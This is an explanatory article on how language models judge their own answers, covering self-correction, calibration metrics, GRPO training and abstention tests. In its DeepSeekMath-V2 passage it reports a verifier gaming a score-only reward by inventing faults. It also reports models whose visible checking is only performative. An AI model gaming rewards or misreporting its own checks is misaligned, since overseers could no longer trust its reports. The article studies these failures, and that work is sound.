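# Self-evaluation in language and multimodal models: judging the correctness of their own answers

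## What it means for a model to evaluate its own answers

Self-evaluation is a model's ability to tell whether an answer it has just produced is right, without access to the correct answer or outside feedback. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and answer questions by producing one token after another. Multimodal models extend this design to other kinds of input, usually images, so they can answer questions about a chart or a geometry diagram. Researchers study how reliable a model's judgements of its own answers are and whether training can improve them.

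*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an exchange in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The model reasoned that two yogurts are half a pack, which makes $2.50 a day, and correctly answered $75. The researchers then sent a fixed instruction, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model replied that it had made a mistake. It got the same daily cost but multiplied it by 15, the number of packs, instead of by 30 days, and changed its answer to $37.50.

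The same instruction helped the model correct an error on another problem. A host who has invited 16 friends needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, which already allows for a quarter of them being absent, and each bag costs $2. The model first subtracted the absent quarter twice and got $18, but on review it reached the correct answer of $24. On a third problem, about flocks of sheep, the model began its review by apologizing for a mistake, then repeated the same calculation and kept its correct total of 260.

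Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, write 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an arrow for the review. The yogurt exchange is 1→0, the gift bags are 0→1, the sheep are 1→1, and a wrong answer that stays wrong is 0→0. Over a whole set of questions, the change in accuracy equals the share of 0→1 answers minus the share of 1→0 answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report the shares of all four cases for several models. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, review changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore moved only from 35.0% to 34.5%, although review had changed whether 26% of the answers were correct.

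### Five abilities

People who say that a model "can check itself" may mean any of several things. The yogurt problem is enough to tell them apart.

| Ability | In the yogurt problem |
|---|---|
| Being right | Answering $75 |
| Well-calibrated confidence | Attaching 90% to the answer, when nine in ten of the answers that get 90% are right |
| Correct verdict | Judging that $75 is right, or that $37.50 is wrong |
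| Locating the error | Pointing to the multiplication by 15 in the solution that ends in $37.50 |
| Repairing the error | Multiplying by 30 and arriving at $75 |

A model can have one of these and lack the next. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that models fine-tuned on human feedback looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that rescaling their probabilities with a single constant largely fixed the problem. Rescaling keeps the options in the same order, so the models would still pick the same answers, which means only their confidence was at fault.

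Good calibration does not guarantee useful verdicts. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer 60% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence does not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Skill at answering does not guarantee good verdicts either. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems and found that its verdicts on its own solutions did not improve as much as the solutions did.

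Work on proofs shows most clearly that a model can judge an answer correctly without correctly identifying its errors. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Their first reward depended only on the score, so the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by matching the human experts' score while listing faults that did not exist. After they added a reward for the quality of the listed faults, that quality, as rated by a second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

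Language models have trouble locating errors even in simple tasks. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, each labelled with its first faulty step, if any. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, named the exact step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models that do very well on mathematical word problems also struggle to find the first wrong step in a student's solution.

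To study repair separately from error-finding, Tyen and colleagues gave a model the location of its own first error, had it write a different step there, and let it finish the solution. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%, so most of the benefit came from knowing where the error was. More than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong even when the model was given the location.

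Most experiments check only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. In the logical deduction part of the same collection, 45 of the 300 solutions reach the right answer and 294 contain a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues give an example from a multimodal model that was asked for the height of a water container in a picture. The model calculated 0.0288 metres, which was not among the options, and chose the nearest one, 0.08, which was correct. Its review listed an error in the conversion from centimetres to metres, but the model then repeated the same conversion and kept its answer, so the notation above records the case as 1→1 despite the faulty reasoning.

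### Whose answer, and with what help

For a model, judging its own answer differs from judging another model's, even when the prompt looks identical. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. They suggested that a model's own answers tend to lie close to its own borderline between valid and invalid. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models from several families in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that models better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers as correct. These stronger solvers were slightly less likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from unrelated models.

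A more likely explanation than favouritism is that a model tends to make the same kinds of error when it checks an answer as when it writes one. To favour its own writing, a model would have to recognise it, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models typically have no explicit way of telling which tokens they produced and which came from a third party. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that a model judging an answer it had just given behaved much like the same model acting as an outside judge, and that the visible chain of reasoning misled it in both roles. Whatever the cause, an experiment in which a model judges answers it didn't write measures a skill related to self-evaluation but distinct from it. The 52.9% for GPT-4 comes from such an experiment, since Google's PaLM 2 wrote the solutions.

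A model may also use outside help to review its answer. Huang and colleagues use the term *intrinsic self-correction* for review without such help, when the model has only the question, its earlier text and what it learned in training. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the outside sources used in other experiments: code interpreters and proof assistants, search engines, human comments, stronger models, and "oracle" information, meaning the correct answer. A second model counts as outside help even when the whole procedure is automatic, and the survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) also classifies it that way.

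Using an answer key to decide when a model stops reviewing its answers can turn a loss in accuracy into a gain. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 got 75.9% right at the first attempt. When Huang and colleagues used the key to stop the review as soon as an answer was correct, accuracy rose to 84.3%. Without the key, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review. With the key, the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one, because it never reviewed a right answer.

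A review prompt can also help the model by including information that the first prompt left out. In one earlier experiment, the task was to write a text containing every word on a list, but only the review prompt made clear that all the words had to appear. Review seemed to raise the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, first attempts scored 81.8 and review lowered the score to 75.1.

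A model's review of its own answers can count as intrinsic even if the model was trained to review using known answers, provided it has no access to an answer key during the review. Kamoi and colleagues, however, count such fine-tuning as external information, so comparing claims requires checking which definition each one uses.

### Detecting an error and reporting it

A model's written assessment of its answer is evidence of what the model can detect, but it may overstate or understate that ability. When Shao and colleagues prompted their proof-writing model to produce and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. The model may have missed the flaws, or it may have registered them in some form and left them out of the text. To tell which, a tester needs another way to measure the model's judgement, such as the one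 Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). They show the model a question and a proposed answer, offer the options "True" and "False", and read off the probability the model assigns to "True" before it writes anything. If that probability is high for right answers and low for wrong ones while the written assessments approve everything, the model has information about correctness that its written assessments omit.

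In the opposite case, a model writes as if it had checked its answer but has detected nothing. The apology in the sheep problem is one example, though the prompt came close to requesting one. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of the outputs of the Qwen3 models, against 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Such phrases alone are weak evidence of real checking. Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which most of this visible checking had little influence on the final answer.

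### Why the ability matters

A model that can recognise its correct answers can abstain when it judges an answer wrong. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If it gives only the answers it accepts, 50 out of 60, or 83%, are right, but it withholds ten right answers. It can also write many answers and select the best, as Shao and colleagues do with 32 attempts at each competition problem, or revise an answer until it finds no more faults. Its verdicts can serve as a training signal where no answer key exists, but only to the extent that the model judges better than it answers (the generation-verification gap). Each verdict requires another call to the model, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares verdicts with a signal that needs no extra call, the probability that the model gave to its answer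 while writing it.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Many attempts to improve self-evaluation use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model treated as a probability distribution over outputs, where $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. To *sample* an answer is to draw one output from that distribution, so the same question can yield different answers. In mathematics, a short program usually computes the reward by comparing the sampled answer with the known correct one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The same method can train a model to judge answers, with the program comparing the model's judgement to a label that records whether the answer was right.

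A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy question nearly every answer earns it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The policy samples a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_G$, and output $i$ receives the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

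With two right answers in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With seven right, each right answer gets only +0.38 and the single wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Wang and colleagues discard such groups. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need the second network that PPO, an older method, uses to estimate expected reward.

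Training then raises, for each token, the quantity

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. The clipping limits the size of a step. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a token in a good answer gets no further credit once its probability has grown by a quarter. The last term, the *KL penalty*, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before the training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04, and some later versions of the method omit the term.

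A review adds a second turn to the conversation. For a question $q$ and a review prompt $x$, Wang and colleagues sample a first answer and then a second one that depends on it:

$$y_1 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q), \qquad y_2 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_1, x)$$

They treat the pair $(y_1, y_2)$ as one *trajectory* with one reward. This is a problem because, as *FIPO* (2026) notes, GRPO gives every token of a trajectory the same advantage, whatever the token contributed. Suppose a group of four trajectories is 1→1, 0→1, 1→0 and 0→0, where each pair shows whether the first and final answers are right (1) or wrong (0), and the reward is 1 when the final answer is right. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the 0→1 trajectory, the wrong first answer receives +1, as does the correction that follows, and in the 1→0 trajectory the right first answer receives −1.

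## Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

One way to check whether training has improved a model's self-evaluation is to record the model's confidence that each answer is right, as a number between 0 and 1, and compare those numbers with an answer key. Researchers can obtain the confidence number in several ways, which require different kinds of access to the model and don't all measure the same thing.

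### Where the number comes from

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when shown its own answer. Measuring it requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services hide.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a "value head", a small extra output that converts the model's internal state at the end of the question into this probability. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data, so the head learned to predict the share of right answers. The method requires access to the model's weights and questions with known answers.

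The value head is a classifier on internal activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output. Such a classifier can also use the activations from after the model has answered to estimate whether that answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, so their results don't show how much information about correctness the activations held before fine-tuning. A stricter test leaves the model unchanged and trains only the classifier.

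Asking a model to write its confidence as a percentage requires the least access to the model. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that this percentage is itself generated text. It may reflect habits from training, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the reasoning before it. Users will act on the number anyway, so its reliability is worth measuring.

Agreement among samples can also be measured from text alone, but it requires many calls. The tester asks the same question repeatedly and uses the share of samples that give the same answer as the confidence. Majority voting uses the same samples to choose an answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested a related measure, the entropy of the model's answers, which is low when the samples are alike. They estimated it from 200 samples per question. Low entropy was associated with correct answers on trivia, but on programming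 problems the association weakened as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. In an extreme example they credit to Owain Evans, the question asks for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers in that range at random will be right about three times in four, although its samples will rarely agree.

| Source of the confidence | Access needed |
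|---|---|
| P(True) | Token probabilities, and one more call per answer |
| P(IK) from a value head | Weights, and training questions with known answers |
| Stated percentage | Text output |
| Agreement among samples | Text output, and many calls per question |
| Classifier on activations | Internal activations, and labelled answers to train on |

The correct confidence also depends on when it is measured. *CALIBER* (2026) separates a reasoning model's confidence before it thinks, which concerns whether it can solve the question, from its confidence afterwards, which concerns the answer it reached. If a model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, its confidence should be 0.3 before it starts and close to 1 once it has found a valid solution. A tester who compared the earlier 0.3 with that one success would wrongly call the model underconfident.

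### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers that have similar confidence. For each group $b$, containing $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, the tester takes the gap between the share of right answers and the mean confidence, then averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

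The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

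Suppose two models each answer the same ten questions and get six right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.9 to its right answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.262 |
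| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 and gets six right, so its calibration error is zero. Model B gives its six right answers a confidence of 0.9, a gap of 0.1 from their accuracy, and its four wrong answers a confidence of 0.8, a gap of 0.8. Its calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. The Brier scores are (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24 for A and (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.64)/10 = 0.262 for B. AUROC compares confidence across the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Model A ties on every pair, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, while Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair, which gives an AUROC of 1.

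Calibration alone does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Model A has a lower calibration error and Brier score than Model B, but its confidence is always 0.6, so a user can't use it to discard wrong answers. With Model B, a cut-off at 0.85 keeps all six right answers and removes all four wrong ones. Replacing Model B's 0.9 with 1 and its 0.8 with 0 also brings its calibration error and Brier score to zero, while no rescaling of Model A's constant 0.6 can separate right answers from wrong ones.

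The calibration error also depends on how the answers are grouped. If a tester puts everything from 0.8 to 1 in one group, Model B's mean confidence is 0.86 and its error falls to 0.26. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups of equal size, which is reasonable with thousands of answers. With ten answers, each group would hold a single answer, and Model A's error would rise from 0 to 0.48.

Brier scores are hard to compare across tasks, because a model that always states its average accuracy $a$ as its confidence gets a score of $a(1-a)$. If it answers 5% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.05, it gets a low (good) score of 0.0475, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues warn of this effect in their own results, where the smallest models failed nearly every problem on the harder tasks.

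### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Except in one brief experiment, the models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models were well calibrated as long as the prompt listed the options by letter and the model answered with a letter. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

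The models then answered open questions and judged their own answers with P(True). The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, filling in the missing word in a passage, GSM8K word problems and short Python programs. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5, although for the largest model it still separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably. Adding 20 examples mostly improved calibration and did less for AUROC, which measures how well P(True) ranks right answers above wrong ones.

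Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost every case. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and the difference was bigger for larger models. Kadavath and colleagues took this to mean that checking improves faster than answering as models grow. They tested only one family of models, and they expected models with further training to be less well calibrated.

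Showing a model several of its own samples also improved its judgement, considerably on tasks with short answers but less on programs and word problems. One prompt contained a question about who the third US president was, the model's five attempts (Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington), and Monroe as the answer to judge. Since the prompt shows that Jefferson came up twice, some of the gain may come from agreement among the samples and not from a better check of the answer itself.

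P(IK) was a more ambitious test because the model had to predict which questions it could answer. A head trained only on trivia worked well on new trivia questions, but its results on other tasks were uneven.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on the first four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
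| Missing word | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The head trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were badly calibrated. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On the missing-word task, the trivia-trained head gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always predicting 0.5. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, where the broader training replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

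A head like this could learn only which questions are hard for any model. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, though the gap of about six points is small. P(IK) also depends on the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added the relevant Wikipedia article.

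### After reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Many current models go through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, which ignores the model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) follows an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through GRPO training on mathematics and tests it on competition problems. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

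Those figures alone do not show that the model became worse at ranking its answers by confidence, since AUROC depends only on their order. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does show this, reporting that AUROC got steadily worse during GRPO as accuracy improved. Worse ranking is the more serious fault, because rescaling the confidence cannot restore the order. The paper calls AUROC a "relative calibration metric", so its "calibration degradation" is a loss of discrimination in the terms used here. It attributes this loss to the way GRPO calculates advantages, which does not favour better confidence.

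Reinforcement learning may also leave existing overconfidence in place. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns directly from correct decisions. The GRPO models were 3% more accurate on average, but most of their confidences stayed near 1, much as before training. Supervised fine-tuning reduced calibration error to about 7% on commonsense questions and 4% on content moderation. A likely reason is that a model trained with GRPO writes out its reasoning before it decides. This reasoning nearly determines the final token, so the token's probability is close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. Some newer methods, such as Self-Evaluation Elicitation (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, 2026), reward well-calibrated confidence or accurate self-assessment.

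Longer reasoning does not reliably help either. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied how many tokens Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for thinking. On statements about climate science, the model's overconfidence grew from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% with 384 tokens. On a second set of statements, from the cancer agency IARC, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Overconfidence was measured against the confidence that human experts had assigned to each statement, so the experiment is good evidence that thinking can inflate a model's estimate of how certain a finding is, but weaker evidence about its confidence in its own answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* also links larger reasoning budgets to overconfidence, using the models' stated percentages.

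*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that asking reasoning models to think step by step changed neither their accuracy nor their calibration on average. It also found that more accurate models were much better calibrated, but this correlation can arise without any self-knowledge. For example, a model that gives 0.9 confidence to every answer has a calibration error of 0.1 on questions where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.6 where it is right 30% of the time.

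Comparing average confidence with accuracy can be misleading, as a small case study of recent models shows. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers and state their confidence. In the basic version of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with a mean confidence of 64%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, at 94% right and 67% confident, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time at 88% confidence. Across the four versions of the matching task, stated confidence was unrelated or negatively related to correctness for five of the six models. Lee used only three texts, chosen because their style is at odds with the writers' ages, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

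### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might predict many facts about itself besides whether its answer will be right. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests nine kinds of self-prediction against the model's actual behavior. One is the chance of answering correctly, much like P(IK) given as a stated number. Another is whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. In one example, the researchers added a short misleading statement to a word problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Asked separately, both models predicted that the added statement would make no difference.

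Raw scores on such tests can overstate a model's ability. A model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases can score 95% by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall frequencies, and call the remainder *skill*. Their example score for one of the numerical tasks is one minus the squared error. Under that rule, Model A from the ten-answer example would score 0.76, the same as a dummy that always gives the average, so its skill is zero. Model B would score 0.738, for a skill of −0.022, even though it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. This kind of skill score removes the credit for guessing the average, but it still penalises a model whose numbers are on the wrong scale, so it can't replace AUROC.

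Across 18 models, skill was measurable but far from perfect, and it did not track general ability. Some smaller models showed more skill than several stronger ones at predicting changes to their answers. Reinforcement learning on synthetic examples raised overall skill in three families of open-weight models, with some transfer to tasks outside the training set. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over between models and concluded that the gains are not clear evidence of introspection. A model may predict better because it has learned how language models usually behave, a concern that also applies to P(IK).

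### Declining to answer

Abstention is a measure of self-evaluation that requires no confidence number at all. The tester allows the model to decline a question and records what it does when it doesn't know. In the AA-Omniscience test, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, models answer factual questions without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort the responses into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$), and define

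$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In the fall of 2026, it varied widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for the small LFM3-1.7B.

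A new model can improve sharply on this measure without becoming less accurate, as GPT-6 Astra did. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the firm revised the test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% is not directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

People can easily misread the hallucination rate as the share of all answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which means that about 12% of its responses were wrong. But 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it did not get right is a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. To find the share of all questions answered wrongly, multiply the hallucination rate by one minus the accuracy:

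| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026 version of the test) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025 version) | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025 version) | 16% | 26% | about 22% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 but gave almost twice as many wrong answers, even though it took an easier version of the test. It knew much less, so it had many more occasions to guess. The hallucination rate shows how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, but estimating how many false statements to expect requires the last column.

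The hallucination rate also depends on how readily a model answers when unsure. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, answering with confidence $q$ earns $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ on average, so answering raises the expected score whenever $q$ is above 0.5. Model A, with confidence 0.6, should therefore answer all ten questions. Its net score is then +20, and its hallucination rate is 100% because it gets four questions wrong and abstains on none. If it abstained every time, its hallucination rate and net score would both be zero. When AA-Omniscience launched, a model that never answered would have ranked fourth out of 36 on net score.

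Other tests use the same term for a different quantity. *KGHaluBench* (2026) counts hallucinations as a share of all responses. Its first check is whether a response matches the description of the person or thing in question. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both passed this check on 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined far more often. If hallucinations were divided by the number of responses that did not pass, as in AA-Omniscience, the rates would be about 49% and 96%. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. Neither calculation shows whether the models declined the questions they would have answered incorrectly. Testing this would require making them answer those questions too and counting how many they get right.

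## Measuring verdicts and revisions

Most users see a model's decisions to call an answer right or wrong or to replace it, but not its confidence numbers. Testers measure these decisions with two procedures. In a verdict test, the model gets the question and its own answer and judges whether the answer is correct. In a revision test, the model reviews its answer and gives a second one, and the tester checks both against an answer key.

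The two tests can give very different results for the same model. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, ran both on the wrong answers of three models. The verdict prompt asked for the word CORRECT or INCORRECT, a confidence level and a brief explanation. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong answers, but it repaired 43 of the 148 when a separate prompt told it to check its solution and correct any errors. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of 168 and repaired 45. A model can repair an answer it would not have flagged, because a review often leads it to solve the problem again.

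### Scoring verdicts

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) measures revisions by comparing accuracy before and after. A verdict leaves the answer unchanged, so the paper treats it as a classification, which three numbers describe. *Recall on right answers* is the share of the model's right answers that it accepts. *Recall on wrong answers* is the share of its wrong answers that it flags. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two.

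The share of correct verdicts can be misleading. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and always gives the verdict "correct", 90% of its verdicts are correct, though it has detected no errors. The table compares this strategy with flagging 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

| Judge | Model's accuracy | Correct verdicts | Recall on right answers | Recall on wrong answers | Balanced accuracy |
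|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flags 60% of wrong, 10% of right | 90% | 87% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Always "correct" | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flags 60% of wrong, 10% of right | 80% | 84% | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The empty judge has a higher share of correct verdicts than the other judge on the stronger model and a lower share on the weaker one. Balanced accuracy ranks the two judges the same way in both cases, because it gives right and wrong answers equal total weight however many there are of each. Balanced accuracy also equals AUROC when verdicts are yes or no. A random right answer gets a better verdict than a random wrong one in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of pairs and the same verdict in 42%. AUROC counts ties as half, so it is 54% + 21% = 75%.

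Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested Reflexion, a method in which a model judges its own answer and tries again only if it finds the answer wrong. On two mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged all of its answers correct, so it never retried. Reflexion then amounted to a single ordinary attempt, with no outward sign that this had happened.

A test of a model's verdicts needs to include right answers as well as wrong ones. Li collected verdicts only on wrong answers, so GPT-3.5's 82% recall could come from good judgement or from flagging nearly every answer. A strong model also makes few errors, so its recall is hard to estimate precisely. DeepSeek's model made 30 errors on Li's 500 problems and flagged 17 of them, or 57%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 75%.

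### What a second attempt changes

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be first-attempt and second-attempt accuracy. Both include the answers that stay right, so they differ only by the repaired and the spoiled answers:

$$a_2 = a_1 + \text{wrong-to-right share} - \text{right-to-wrong share}$$

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, report results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. Before any special training, review corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all questions and spoiled right answers on 15.8%, so accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

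Many evaluations publish only accuracy before and after revision. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracy on MATH of 75.12% without review and 74.92% with a review method called RCI. RCI may have changed almost no answers, or corrected and spoiled many in nearly equal numbers.

Published totals limit what the missing counts can be. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 after one review. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong at first, so the review repaired between 0 and 9 answers, a repair rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, and spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. When an answer key was used to exclude right answers from review, the total rose to 195, so that review must have repaired four answers.

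The two counts also determine whether a change could be luck. McNemar's test, which Stav and colleagues use, excludes answers whose correctness stayed the same and tests whether repairs and losses differ by more than would be expected if each were equally likely. With 10 repairs and 2 losses, the net gain is eight, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. With 54 repairs and 46 losses, the net gain is also eight, but chance would produce such a gap about 48% of the time.

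### When review pays

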